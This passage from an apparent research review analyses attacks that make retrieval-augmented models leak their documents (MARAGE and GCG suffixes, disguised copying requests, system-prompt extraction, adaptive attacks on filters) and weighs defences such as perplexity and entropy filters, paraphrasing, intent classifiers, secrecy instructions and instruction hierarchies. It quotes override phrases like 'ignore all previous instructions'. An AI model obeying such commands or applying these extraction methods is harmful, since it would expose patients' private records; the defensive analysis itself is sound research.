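### MARAGE's probes

Hu and colleagues looked for a lasting influence with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They ran 50 web pages with their questions through Llama-3, with and without a suffix, and recorded the output of the attention calculation in three layers at several points in the answer. They then trained a linear classifier on 60% of the 100 examples to predict from this output whether the prompt had contained the suffix, and tested it on the other 40%. They did the same for PLeak and for a plain command to repeat the context.

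The team reported the results as $\mathcal{V}$-usable information, a measure introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It gives the number of bits that a particular family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, here the linear ones, can extract about a label. If $Z$ is the label (attacked or not) and $O$ the attention output, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(O \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid O)$$

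The two terms measure how badly the best classifier in the family predicts the label without and with the attention output:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid O) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[O](Z)]$$

Here $f[O](Z)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label after receiving $O$, while $\varnothing$ is an empty input and "inf" is the lowest value that any classifier in the family can reach. Half of the examples were attacked, so without any input the best classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. A classifier that is always certain and correct has a loss of $-\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The measure therefore runs from 0, when the attention output doesn't help, to 1, when a classifier can use it to predict every label correctly and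 with certainty. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) cautions that estimates from a small sample can differ from the true value.

The table gives the scores for layer 31, near the end of the model's 32 layers.

| Attack | Token 5 | Token 10 | Token 50 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0.458 | 0.259 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PLeak | 0.827 | 0.615 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
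| MARAGE | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.982 |

A score of 0.982 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.99 every time, and a score of 0.024 to about 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. Hu and colleagues conclude that MARAGE's effect on the model lasts, while the effects of the other two attacks fade. They think this is why MARAGE can extract long documents.

### Why the probes don't settle the question

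The difference between 0.982 and 0.024 is too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 test examples per classifier. But by token 100, Llama-3 is copying a web page in a successful attack and answering a question in the run without a suffix. The activations depend on the words already in the output, so a classifier could separate the two runs by recognising copied text, even if the suffix no longer had any influence.

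The low scores have a similar explanation. The plain command scored only 0.082 on exact match with these pages, and in Hu and colleagues' example of a failure, the model declined to repeat its input and summarised the page instead. Such an output resembles an ordinary answer, so the activations for the two would be hard to tell apart. The probe results could therefore reflect which attacks succeeded, and they would look much the same if every suffix stopped mattering after the first few words.

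Hu and colleagues chose a simple classifier because a powerful one could find complicated patterns of its own and exaggerate what the activations contain. That choice doesn't help when the two sets of runs differ in an obvious way. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows why a comparison with the text is needed. Raghav had one AI agent press another to reveal a secret, and used a linear probe on Qwen3-32B's activations to identify responses that would leak it. The probe ranked a leaking response above a non-leaking one 98% of the time, but a classifier that used only the words of the latest message did so 96% of the time, so nearly all of the probe's success was possible without looking inside the model.

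Information that a probe can find may also have no effect on the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties they don't need for their task, and that probes can detect them. The MARAGE study may contain an example. In layer 11, the plain command still scored 0.365 at token 50, although it rarely made the model copy a whole page. The activations may simply have encoded the command's presence in the prompt.

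Only an intervention can show whether a difference in activations affects behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend steering, or editing the activations as in the refusal experiments, as one such test. A detectable difference may not affect behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect made-up claims in models with more than a billion parameters, but steering along the directions the probes had found did not produce factual answers in any of the seven models tested. Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations.

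A simple experiment could separate the suffix's influence from that of the copied text. Researchers would take a successful attack, keep the first 100 tokens of the output, delete the suffix from the prompt, and let the model continue. Unlike attention knockout, this test needs no access to the model's internals. If the model kept copying to the end of the document, the suffix would not be needed after the first 100 tokens, but if the copying stopped, the suffix must have still been contributing. Repeating the test with the first 1, 5 and 20 tokens would show how soon the copying can continue without the suffix.

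The reverse test would keep the suffix but replace the first 100 output tokens with those of an ordinary answer. If the suffix has a strong lasting influence, the model might return to copying. Researchers could also rerun the probes on pairs of runs with the same output so far, one with the suffix and one without. A score near 1 would then show that the suffix still affected the activations, because the output text could not explain the difference.

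### Why the decoding method matters

MARAGE's score on the biomedical passages depended heavily on decoding, which is how software picks tokens. MARAGE scored 0.883 with beam search, 0.693 with random sampling and 0.647 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It is surprising that greedy decoding scored lowest, because a model that is almost certain of each copied word should copy best when it never picks an unlikely one.

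One explanation is that greedy decoding sometimes misses the start. Suppose that the first word of a note has a probability of 0.3 and the first word of an ordinary answer has 0.5. After that, each copied word has a probability of 0.99 and each word of the answer has 0.7. Greedy decoding begins the answer and never returns to the note. Beam search keeps both openings for a while, and after five words the copy is ahead:

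$$0.3 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.29, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.12$$

Ott and colleagues saw this in translation, where wider beams produced more copies of the source sentence. The increase was small, from 2.6% of outputs with a beam of one candidate to 3.5% with a beam of twenty, but nobody had tuned the prompts to make copying likely.

Hu and colleagues explain the failures differently, saying that greedy decoding often produces repetitive or nonsensical text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each repetition of a sentence makes the next more likely and that greedy decoding strengthens this effect, while *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that random sampling reduces it. The mechanism that sustains copying could also cause such loops. If a discharge letter contains the same phrase twice, an induction head may match the wrong occurrence and send the model back to an earlier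 line. Checking whether the failed outputs went wrong at the first word or partway through would show which explanation matters more.

With random sampling, copying can fail at any point because the software occasionally picks an unlikely word. If these slips were independent and caused all the failures, a score of 0.693 on passages averaging 160 tokens would fall to about 0.15 on pages of 830 tokens. If most failures happened at the start, the score would hardly depend on length. Hu and colleagues compared decoding methods only on the short passages, so it is unclear how much sampling would protect a long case note.

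## Filtering queries before they reach the model

Once a model has begun to copy a case note, the copied words help prompt it to copy more, so an operator may do better to stop an attack before the copying starts. The clinic could check every query on arrival and block or alter the suspicious ones. Some filters look for text that no person would write. Others rewrite the query so that a suffix no longer works, or judge whether the user is trying to extract documents. Filters catch gibberish suffixes fairly easily but have more trouble with readable requests for the notes, especially when the attacker disguises them.

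### Perplexity filters

GCG and MARAGE choose tokens for their effect on the model, so their suffixes usually look like gibberish. A perplexity filter runs the query through a language model, which can be small, and flags the query if its perplexity is above a threshold the operator chooses. Perplexity, which was used earlier to compare MARAGE's text collections, is $e$ raised to the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens, where $-\log P$ measures how surprising each token is, in nats.

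Suppose a patient's question has 30 tokens averaging 3 nats each, and an attacker appends a 20-token suffix averaging 9. The perplexities are

$$e^{3} \approx 20, \qquad e^{9} \approx 8{,}100, \qquad \exp\left(\frac{30 \times 3 + 20 \times 9}{50}\right) = e^{5.4} \approx 221$$

for the question, the suffix and the whole query. The question dilutes the suffix, and a longer question dilutes it more. With 200 tokens of ordinary text in front of the same suffix, the whole query would score only about 35, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless queries.

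Filters therefore often score short windows, such as ten tokens at a time, and flag the query if any window's perplexity is too high. In the example, two of the windows lie entirely inside the suffix and score about 8,100 each, however long the question is. Real suffixes can score even higher. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes, or about 10.3 nats per token.

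Both versions did well in early tests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested them against GCG suffixes on five models with about seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. The windowed filter caught every attack, and the whole-query filter missed 1% of attacks on one model.

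They also tested an attack adapted to the filter by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. GCG had difficulty finding suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity. At the largest penalty at which the attack still worked, almost all suffixes passed the whole-query filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, since the shorter suffixes worked more often and the windowed filter caught fewer of them. Shortening may be less useful to an attacker who wants whole documents. Hu and colleagues found that MARAGE's exact-match score on the biomedical passages fell from 0.883 with a 20-token suffix to 0.280 with a 5-token one.

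The bigger problem was false alarms. The whole-query filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%, rising to 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping so many legitimate queries untenable. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity. A clinic would probably see similar false alarms when patients paste in laboratory results, list their medicines or make many spelling mistakes.

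### Fluent suffixes

Newer attacks search for suffixes that read naturally. The fluent suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* had a median perplexity of 23, about the same as the patient's question in the example. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 for the whole prompt stopped GCG's suffixes but missed the fluent ones. Google DeepMind also found that perplexity filtering for Gemini worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. In *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026), a perplexity filter caught between 0% and 40% of fluent adversarial texts. Asking GPT-4o to rate readability caught more of the texts generated by one of the two methods tested.

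Fluent suffixes may still leave other traces. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured the model's uncertainty about each next token instead of its surprise at the token that actually came. This uncertainty, called entropy, is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \log P(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

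where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model is confident about what comes next, $H_t$ is low. An optimised suffix often raises it for many tokens in a row, even when none of those tokens is very surprising.

Their detector takes the operator's system prompt as an example of normal text. It converts each entropy in the user's query into a score $Z_t$, which is 0 at the system prompt's median and positive above it, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

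$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Suppose three tokens of an ordinary question score 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, and the first four tokens of the suffix that follows score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The running total, which can't fall below zero, goes 0.5, 0, 0.2, 1.2, 2.4, 3.3, 4.4. With a threshold of 4, the alarm sounds at the fourth token of the suffix. A single odd word would raise the total briefly, but the ordinary words after it would bring it back down.

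Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the entropy detector on 1,012 attack prompts from five suffix-search methods, most of them designed to produce fluent text, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 88% of the time. Whole-query perplexity did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. That poor result is largely due to this choice of prompts, so perplexity would do better on normal traffic.

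F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best windowed perplexity filter scored 0.74 and the entropy detector 0.82. These scores should be compared with 0.67, which a filter would get by flagging every prompt, because half of the prompts were attacks. The entropy detector is still a clear improvement over the perplexity filter, and 79.6% of its alarms came inside the suffix, which could help an operator remove the suffix and keep the question. But the main test had no suffixes tuned to keep entropy low, so it is unclear how long the advantage would last once attackers knew about the detector.

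### Rewriting or garbling the query

An operator can also alter every query without deciding which ones are attacks. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, so even small changes may stop it from working, and a person's question should still be understandable after them.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. With Vicuna-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. With Guanaco-7B, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% with Guanaco. Part of this loss may have occurred because ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it.

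An attacker can also target the paraphraser. When Jain and colleagues used an open model as the paraphraser, they found a prompt that made it return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. Finding such a prompt without access to the paraphraser's weights would be much harder.

A more basic weakness of paraphrasing for the clinic is that a faithful paraphrase of a readable request to copy the notes is still a request to copy them. Paraphrasing removes gibberish because gibberish has no meaning to preserve. *ALDEN* (2026), which describes an extraction attack on RAG systems, had a language model reword each query before retrieval, and the amount extracted remained high. Rewriting can even help the attacker. Many RAG systems already turn each question into several search queries to find better matches, and Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the average number of different chunks that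 attacks retrieved, especially for badly designed attacks.

Another way to alter the query, which takes less computation, is to split its words into smaller tokens than usual. The text stays the same, but the model receives a different sequence. In Jain and colleagues' tests, splitting words at random reduced the success of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. It also raised the success of harmful requests *without* a suffix from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally split text. On a third model, Falcon-7B, the suffixes succeeded slightly more often with the splitting than without it.

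SmoothLLM makes several copies of the query, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then follows the majority of the answers. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, an 80-character suffix survives intact with probability $0.9^{80}$, or about 1 in 4,600. Some damaged suffixes may still work, but most copies should lead to a refusal.

Short, fluent suffixes largely escape this defence. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) produces suffixes of ordinary words, averaging about three tokens. A phrase that short often keeps its meaning after a typing error or two, so the attack can still win the vote. For the same reasons, paraphrasing and perplexity filters did little against it.

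With ten copies of each query, SmoothLLM also has to run the model ten times. It makes ordinary answers noticeably worse, as the comparison with attention sharpening showed. In a clinic, its random changes could turn one drug name into another or a dose of 20 mg into 70 mg. The vote is also harder to apply to leakage. Software can recognise most refusals by their wording, but to detect a leaked case note, it has to compare the answer with the note.

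### Intent classifiers

An intent classifier judges what the user is asking for, so it can catch readable requests that the other filters miss. Zhang and colleagues tested such defences with LeakDojo, which lets researchers change one component at a time and attribute the difference in leakage to it. They can change either part of an attack (the text that steers the retriever or the command to copy), the language model, the retriever, any extra search or summarising steps, and the filters before and after the model.

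LeakDojo's intent classifier is GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt that describes signs of data theft, such as asking for internal information, telling the model to ignore its instructions or requesting wholesale repetition. It labels each query safe, unsafe or unknown. If a query is unsafe, the classifier removes the malicious instruction and passes on the rest. If it is unknown, simple rules remove common phrases that try to override the system's instructions. Because the query is edited rather than blocked, a patient whose question is wrongly flagged may still get a useful answer.

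The main test is the earlier one, with DeepSeek-V3 and 57,638 financial texts. Leakage is again a share of the maximum possible number of chunks. The table shows two attacks, one that asks stock questions about topics suggested by a language model and one that picks new keywords as it goes. The disguised versions replace the open request for the text with one that presents copying as part of an ordinary task.

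| Filter | Stock questions, open request | Stock questions, disguised | Keywords, open request | Keywords, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | not reported | 48.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 47.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.1% | 47.2% | 12.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 56.8% | 57.4% | 48.7% | 58.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini stopped nearly all leakage from open requests. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier trained to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, did about as well on one attack and less well on the other. Llama Guard 3 made almost no difference because it screens for harmful content, which these requests don't contain. A clinic that installed a general safety filter might therefore get no protection against this kind of theft.

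No filter did much against the disguised requests. A second disguise worked even better, leaking 59.6% with the stock questions despite screening by GPT-4.1-mini. Disguise may also make the language model more likely to comply. Zeng and colleagues' attack leaked only 7.3% from DeepSeek-V3 with no filter, but 59.0% with the second disguise and the filter on. Zhang and colleagues wrote these disguises by hand, so an attacker wouldn't need an optimisation program to write similar ones.

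*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a classifier that rejects suspicious queries. The classifier blocked most queries from five of six attacks, but those five all used the same command to copy the text, so the result mostly shows that a language model can recognise one explicit command. The sixth attack asked harmless-looking questions, which the classifier let through.

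### False alarms and repeated attempts

Zhang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for their classifier, which makes it hard to judge whether a clinic could use it. Even a low rate matters because almost all queries are honest. Suppose the clinic receives 100,000 queries, of which 0.1% are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

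$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{95}{1{,}094} \approx 0.09$$

The filter flags 999 honest queries along with the 95 attacks it catches. With the windowed perplexity filter's 9% false-alarm rate, only about one flagged query in 90 would be an attack, even if the filter caught every attack.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the clinic does after an alarm. If it blocks flagged queries, about 1,000 patients' questions go unanswered. If it sends them through a slower, more careful check, the harm is much smaller. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that operators use perplexity filters to trigger other defences or to help identify malicious users. In one test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, which cut the number of calls by 17% to 22% without making detection worse.

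Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Similar attempts tend to fail together, as with the attention defence, so the real chance is probably lower. But an attacker who finds one wording that passes the filter may be able to reuse it for other questions, which is worse for the clinic than if each attempt were independent. The 20 attempts would also trigger about 19 alarms on average, so a clinic that links alarms to user accounts could suspend the attacker before many notes leak, although an attacker with several accounts would be harder to stop.

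### Attackers who adapt to the filter

A 95% detection rate normally describes attacks that already existed when researchers tested the filter. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and designs attacks to evade it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

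Four of the 12 defences were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used a search in which a language model repeatedly proposed changes to an attack and a program kept the versions that worked best. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% against the other three filters.

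The search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An attacker using the clinic's chat window would learn at most whether a query had failed, and would need more attempts to make the same progress. But the score doesn't seem to be essential. In a competition, more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters, and Nasr and colleagues report that human attackers succeeded in every case they evaluated, even with limited feedback.

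Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, with no apparent attempt to override anything. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

These results seem to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that attackers struggled to evade a perplexity filter. The search method probably explains the difference. Jain and colleagues used GCG, which swaps individual tokens, and Nasr and colleagues agree that attacks guided by gradients are still unreliable. Nasr and colleagues' own search used whole phrases of ordinary language, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag.

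None of these attacks tried to copy documents. In the prompt-injection tests, the attacker hid instructions in material such as emails, where a filter can treat any instruction as suspicious. The clinic's queries are harder to filter in this respect, because patients are supposed to give the assistant instructions. A patient might reasonably ask it to list, compare or quote what the clinic's leaflets say, and a disguised request for case notes could look much the same.

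### Filters and suffixes that cause copying

Little research covers both optimised suffixes and RAG filters. Hu and colleagues suggested using perplexity filters and output filters against MARAGE, but the only defences they tested were instructions in the system prompt, including one to reject jumbled text.

The studies that did test filters on RAG systems used readable commands to make the model copy, even when their attacks included optimised text. For example, in *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) altered chunks they had already extracted to create queries that would retrieve new ones, but used a separate command to make the model copy them. Against systems that screened both queries and answers, the attack did better than its competitors on four of five targets, with extraction rates of 50.7% to 96.3%. These rates are further evidence that current screening can fail badly,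 but they don't show how a filter would handle a suffix that itself causes the copying.

A windowed perplexity filter would probably catch an ordinary MARAGE suffix, because MARAGE's loss doesn't reward natural text. A paraphraser would probably remove it. The effect of an intent classifier is harder to predict. GPT-4.1-mini might label a question followed by gibberish as unsafe. If it returned "unknown" instead, LeakDojo's rules would check for common override phrases. The suffix probably wouldn't contain any, so it could reach the model intact.

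A fluent version of MARAGE would be a more serious test. Requiring natural text might weaken the suffix, as it did with GCG in 2023, and that may matter more when the model must copy a whole page than when it only has to agree to a request. But later methods have found fluent suffixes for jailbreaks, so fluent suffixes may also work for copying. Researchers could find out by tuning suffixes with and without a reward for fluency, then sending them through each kind of filter on a system with a working retriever. They would also need to run the filters on real patients' questions, including ones with spelling mistakes and pasted test results, to measure how many honest users each filter turns away.

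## Secrecy instructions and prompt isolation

If an attack gets past the filters, the clinic can still try to control what the model does with the case notes. It could tell the model to keep them secret, train the model to separate instructions from documents, or have a second model summarise the notes and pass on only the summary. People often call all three measures isolation, but the first two leave the raw notes in the prompt of the model that answers the patient, so that model can still copy them.

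### Telling the model to keep its context secret

The simplest measure is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model to repeat its context. Hu and colleagues tested such an instruction with Llama-3 and the web pages in Rag-12000. It cut the exact-match score from 0.082 to 0.014 for a plain command to repeat the context, but only from 0.796 to 0.788 for MARAGE. Another instruction, to reject queries containing jumbled strings, left MARAGE's score at 0.794. Both reductions in MARAGE's score are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

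Even without the secrecy instruction, the plain command rarely worked on Llama-3 with these pages, so this test can't show how much such an instruction would help with a model that usually obeys the command, such as GPT-5.1. The result for MARAGE is clearer, although it covers only one small model. Hu and colleagues think the instructions failed because they rely on the model to recognise an attack, and the model is poor at recognising optimised strings. They expect better results from training the model on such strings.

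Secrecy instructions work against many readable attacks. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that a secrecy instruction reduced leakage for most of the six attacks it compared. The exception was IKEA, which uses harmless-looking questions and no commands to copy text. IKEA gets paraphrased answers and very little verbatim text. On a Chinese medical collection, for example, its answers had a word-overlap score of 0.23 out of 100 with the retrieved text, compared with 60.71 for an attack with an explicit command. A secrecy instruction may therefore stop open copying while patients' details still leak in paraphrase.

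A persistent attacker can often get around the instruction. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a game played against 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model had a secret in its system prompt and an explicit instruction to protect it, and 296 revealed it. Many of the successful attempts switched to another language, most often French. The study shows that such an instruction is weak protection on most current models, although a secret planted for a game may be easier to extract than a case note, and the study doesn't claim that the same models would leak sensitive data.

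Stronger secrecy instructions may even increase leakage. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the attacker used a program to infer the digits of a secret from a model's responses. Random guessing would get 10% right. With Claude Opus 4.6, the program got 5.4% right when the model had a one-line secrecy instruction, and 64.3% when it had a long formal policy that also forbade paraphrasing or encoding the secret. Four of the five models that leaked were sensitive to the wording in this way. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaked at least 65.6% of the digits under every instruction.

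A firm instruction probably makes the model avoid the secret, and the pattern of avoidance reveals it. A casual instruction isn't necessarily better for the clinic, because it might do less to stop a direct request. The attack recovers only a few digits, not a whole case note, but a patient's date of birth or record number is only a few digits long.

### Why better instruction-following may not help

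Models that follow instructions better may not keep secrets better, even though a secrecy instruction works only if the model follows it. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.578 between leakage and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). Squaring the correlation gives 0.33, so differences in IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in leakage.

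Individual models can depart widely from the trend. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-235B have almost the same IFEval scores, 86.3 and 85.2. Yet the plain command to repeat the context caused leaks on most queries to GPT-5.1 and on only 0.5% to 26.5% of queries to Qwen-3-235B, depending on the knowledge base.

These systems had no dedicated defences, so little stopped the model from obeying the user's command to copy. If the system prompt forbids copying, the model has two conflicting instructions, and being good at following instructions in general doesn't determine which one it follows. To refuse the user's command, the model must also give priority to the operator's instruction.

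### Separating instructions from documents

Much of the research on prompt isolation addresses prompt injection, where the attacker hides a command in an email or web page instead of typing it as a query. The defence marks part of the prompt as instructions and the rest as data, and makes the model obey only the instructions.

The simplest form of prompt isolation puts the data between markers such as XML tags. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods were largely ineffective in earlier tests, presumably because a model is unlikely to treat the markers as a boundary unless it has been trained to.

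According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), *StruQ* (2024) reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data and filters those tokens out of incoming text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ also trains the model on clean examples and on examples with a command planted in the data, so that it learns to ignore the planted command. *SecAlign* (2024) instead trains on pairs of responses, making the response that answers the real instruction more likely and the one that obeys the planted command less likely.

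This fits the clinic's problem poorly. The case notes would go on the data side and the patient's query on the instruction side. The model would learn to ignore a command planted in a note but to obey commands in the query, which is where an attacker would type "repeat the notes".

The clinic could instead put the query on the data side too, and keep only its own instruction, to answer the patient's question, on the trusted side. If the query contained a command to repeat the notes, the model should then process it as text rather than obey it. But the model might also ignore legitimate requests, such as "explain that in simpler words" or "give me a list". Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on a RAG system, though tests of commands hidden in data would at least be relevant.

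### Ranking the operator above the user

A better fit is the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea, and distinguishes it from the separation of instructions and data. It counts unauthorised extraction of a system prompt as a failure of the hierarchy, because the user's request has overridden the operator's. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a typical ranking:

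$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

Here "$\succ$" means "takes priority over", "history" is the earlier conversation, and "tool" covers material that software fetches, such as emails. In its example, a system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside the organisation. Reading a retrieved email that asks for those details is harmless, but acting on it would break the rule. Under the ranking, the model should follow the rule.

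Model developers use similar rankings. According to *When Context Gets Root* (August 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its root rules first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and gives tool output no authority by default. Anthropic's ranking for Claude is explicitly not strict, so a higher-ranked instruction doesn't always take precedence.

The clinic would benefit from such a ranking only if its system prompt contained a secrecy rule. Without one, a request to copy the notes doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, so the model can obey it. Giving the notes a low rank doesn't help either. It stops the model from following instructions in the notes, but it doesn't restrict who may read them.

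The rule also has to be specific. The clinic wants the assistant to use the notes when it answers, so "never reveal anything from the notes" would contradict the assistant's purpose. "Never reveal details that could identify a patient" is more workable, but the model must then judge which details those are, and it could make mistakes even with a perfect ranking.

Current models don't apply the ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that recent evaluations of closed models found the boundary between operator and user brittle, and argues that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request. Models do seem to resist some open attempts to override their instructions. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adding "ignore all previous instructions" to a request for the context made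 the request less successful, apparently because the phrase triggered the models' safety training. A more detailed copying command without that phrase worked best. The resistance may therefore depend more on familiar wording than on a general understanding of which instructions take priority.

### Tests against optimised suffixes

Jia and colleagues tested separation methods against optimised strings, but with the attacker's command hidden in the data. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with versions of it trained with StruQ and SecAlign, using one benchmark of seven language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, and another of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average score for completing the attacker's task, where 1 is complete success. Each cell shows the language-task score first and the multiple-choice score second.

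| Model | Hand-written attack | GCG | GCG adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences stopped most hand-written attacks, but GCG often got through. The adapted attack imitated the reserved markers with ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly and the filter doesn't remove. The GCG scores are rough because they come from only 50 and 25 test cases, but the gap between hand-written and optimised attacks is much too large to be due to chance.

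These results are worse than those the developers reported. *StruQ* reports that its defence cut GCG's success rate on a Llama model from 97% to 58%, and *SecAlign* reports that optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against its defence as against StruQ. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the lack of variety in the earlier tests, which relied mostly on a single planted command to print one particular word. *OET* (2025) also found that GCG strings exposed weaknesses in both defences on several datasets.

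Training also made the model less useful. Its score for ordinary work on the language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. When a judge model compared answers to general instructions, it preferred the StruQ model's answer to the undefended model's in only 21.6% of comparisons, and the SecAlign model's in 36.4%.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with an instruction hierarchy. They used only a hand-written attack, which scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on legitimate tasks, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well. GPT-4o mini is an older model, and newer ones may do better.

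A low success rate for GCG can also mean that the search was too weak. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, made the search easier by using the intermediate versions of the model produced while training a defence, each usually a little harder to attack than the last. They found a suffix for an early version, used it as the starting point for the next, and continued to the finished model. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B. The stepwise search succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ, depending on the underlying model.

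An outside attacker wouldn't have the intermediate versions but can still find the weaknesses. Yang and colleagues approximated those versions by blending the weights of the original and defended models, and the attack then worked on 18 of 20 prompts. They also tuned one suffix on ten prompts with a SecAlign-trained Llama-3 model and tried it, without further tuning, on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended model that Meta had released. It worked 63.9% of the time. Suffixes tuned on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. A clinic that runs a public defended model is therefore exposed to anyone who can tune a suffix on a closely related model.

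None of these suffixes had to overcome an operator's secrecy rule from the user's side of the conversation, and most had to produce only a short phrase. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) comes closer to the clinic's problem. It adds each token's source (system, user or document) to the token's embedding, so the model doesn't have to infer the source from markers. In one of its tests, users try to extract the system prompt, but they use 15 known extraction requests, not suffixes tuned against the model, and they don't try to extract retrieved text.

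To fill the gap, researchers could take an open model trained with an instruction hierarchy, give it a secrecy rule and some documents, and tune a MARAGE suffix with the rule in place. Running the same test on the model before hierarchy training would show how much the training helps. The results for StruQ and SecAlign suggest the training would stop many plain requests and fewer optimised ones.

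### Keeping the notes away from the answering model

The clinic could instead use two models. A summariser reads the retrieved notes and writes a short summary, and an answering model receives only that summary and the patient's question. An attacker who manipulates the answering model can't make it print a sentence it never received, unless the model guesses it.

Information theory makes this guarantee precise. Let $D$ be the notes, $Z$ the summary, $Y$ the answer and $q$ the query. If the answering model learns about the notes only through the summary, then

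$$I(D; Y \mid q) \leq I(D; Z \mid q)$$

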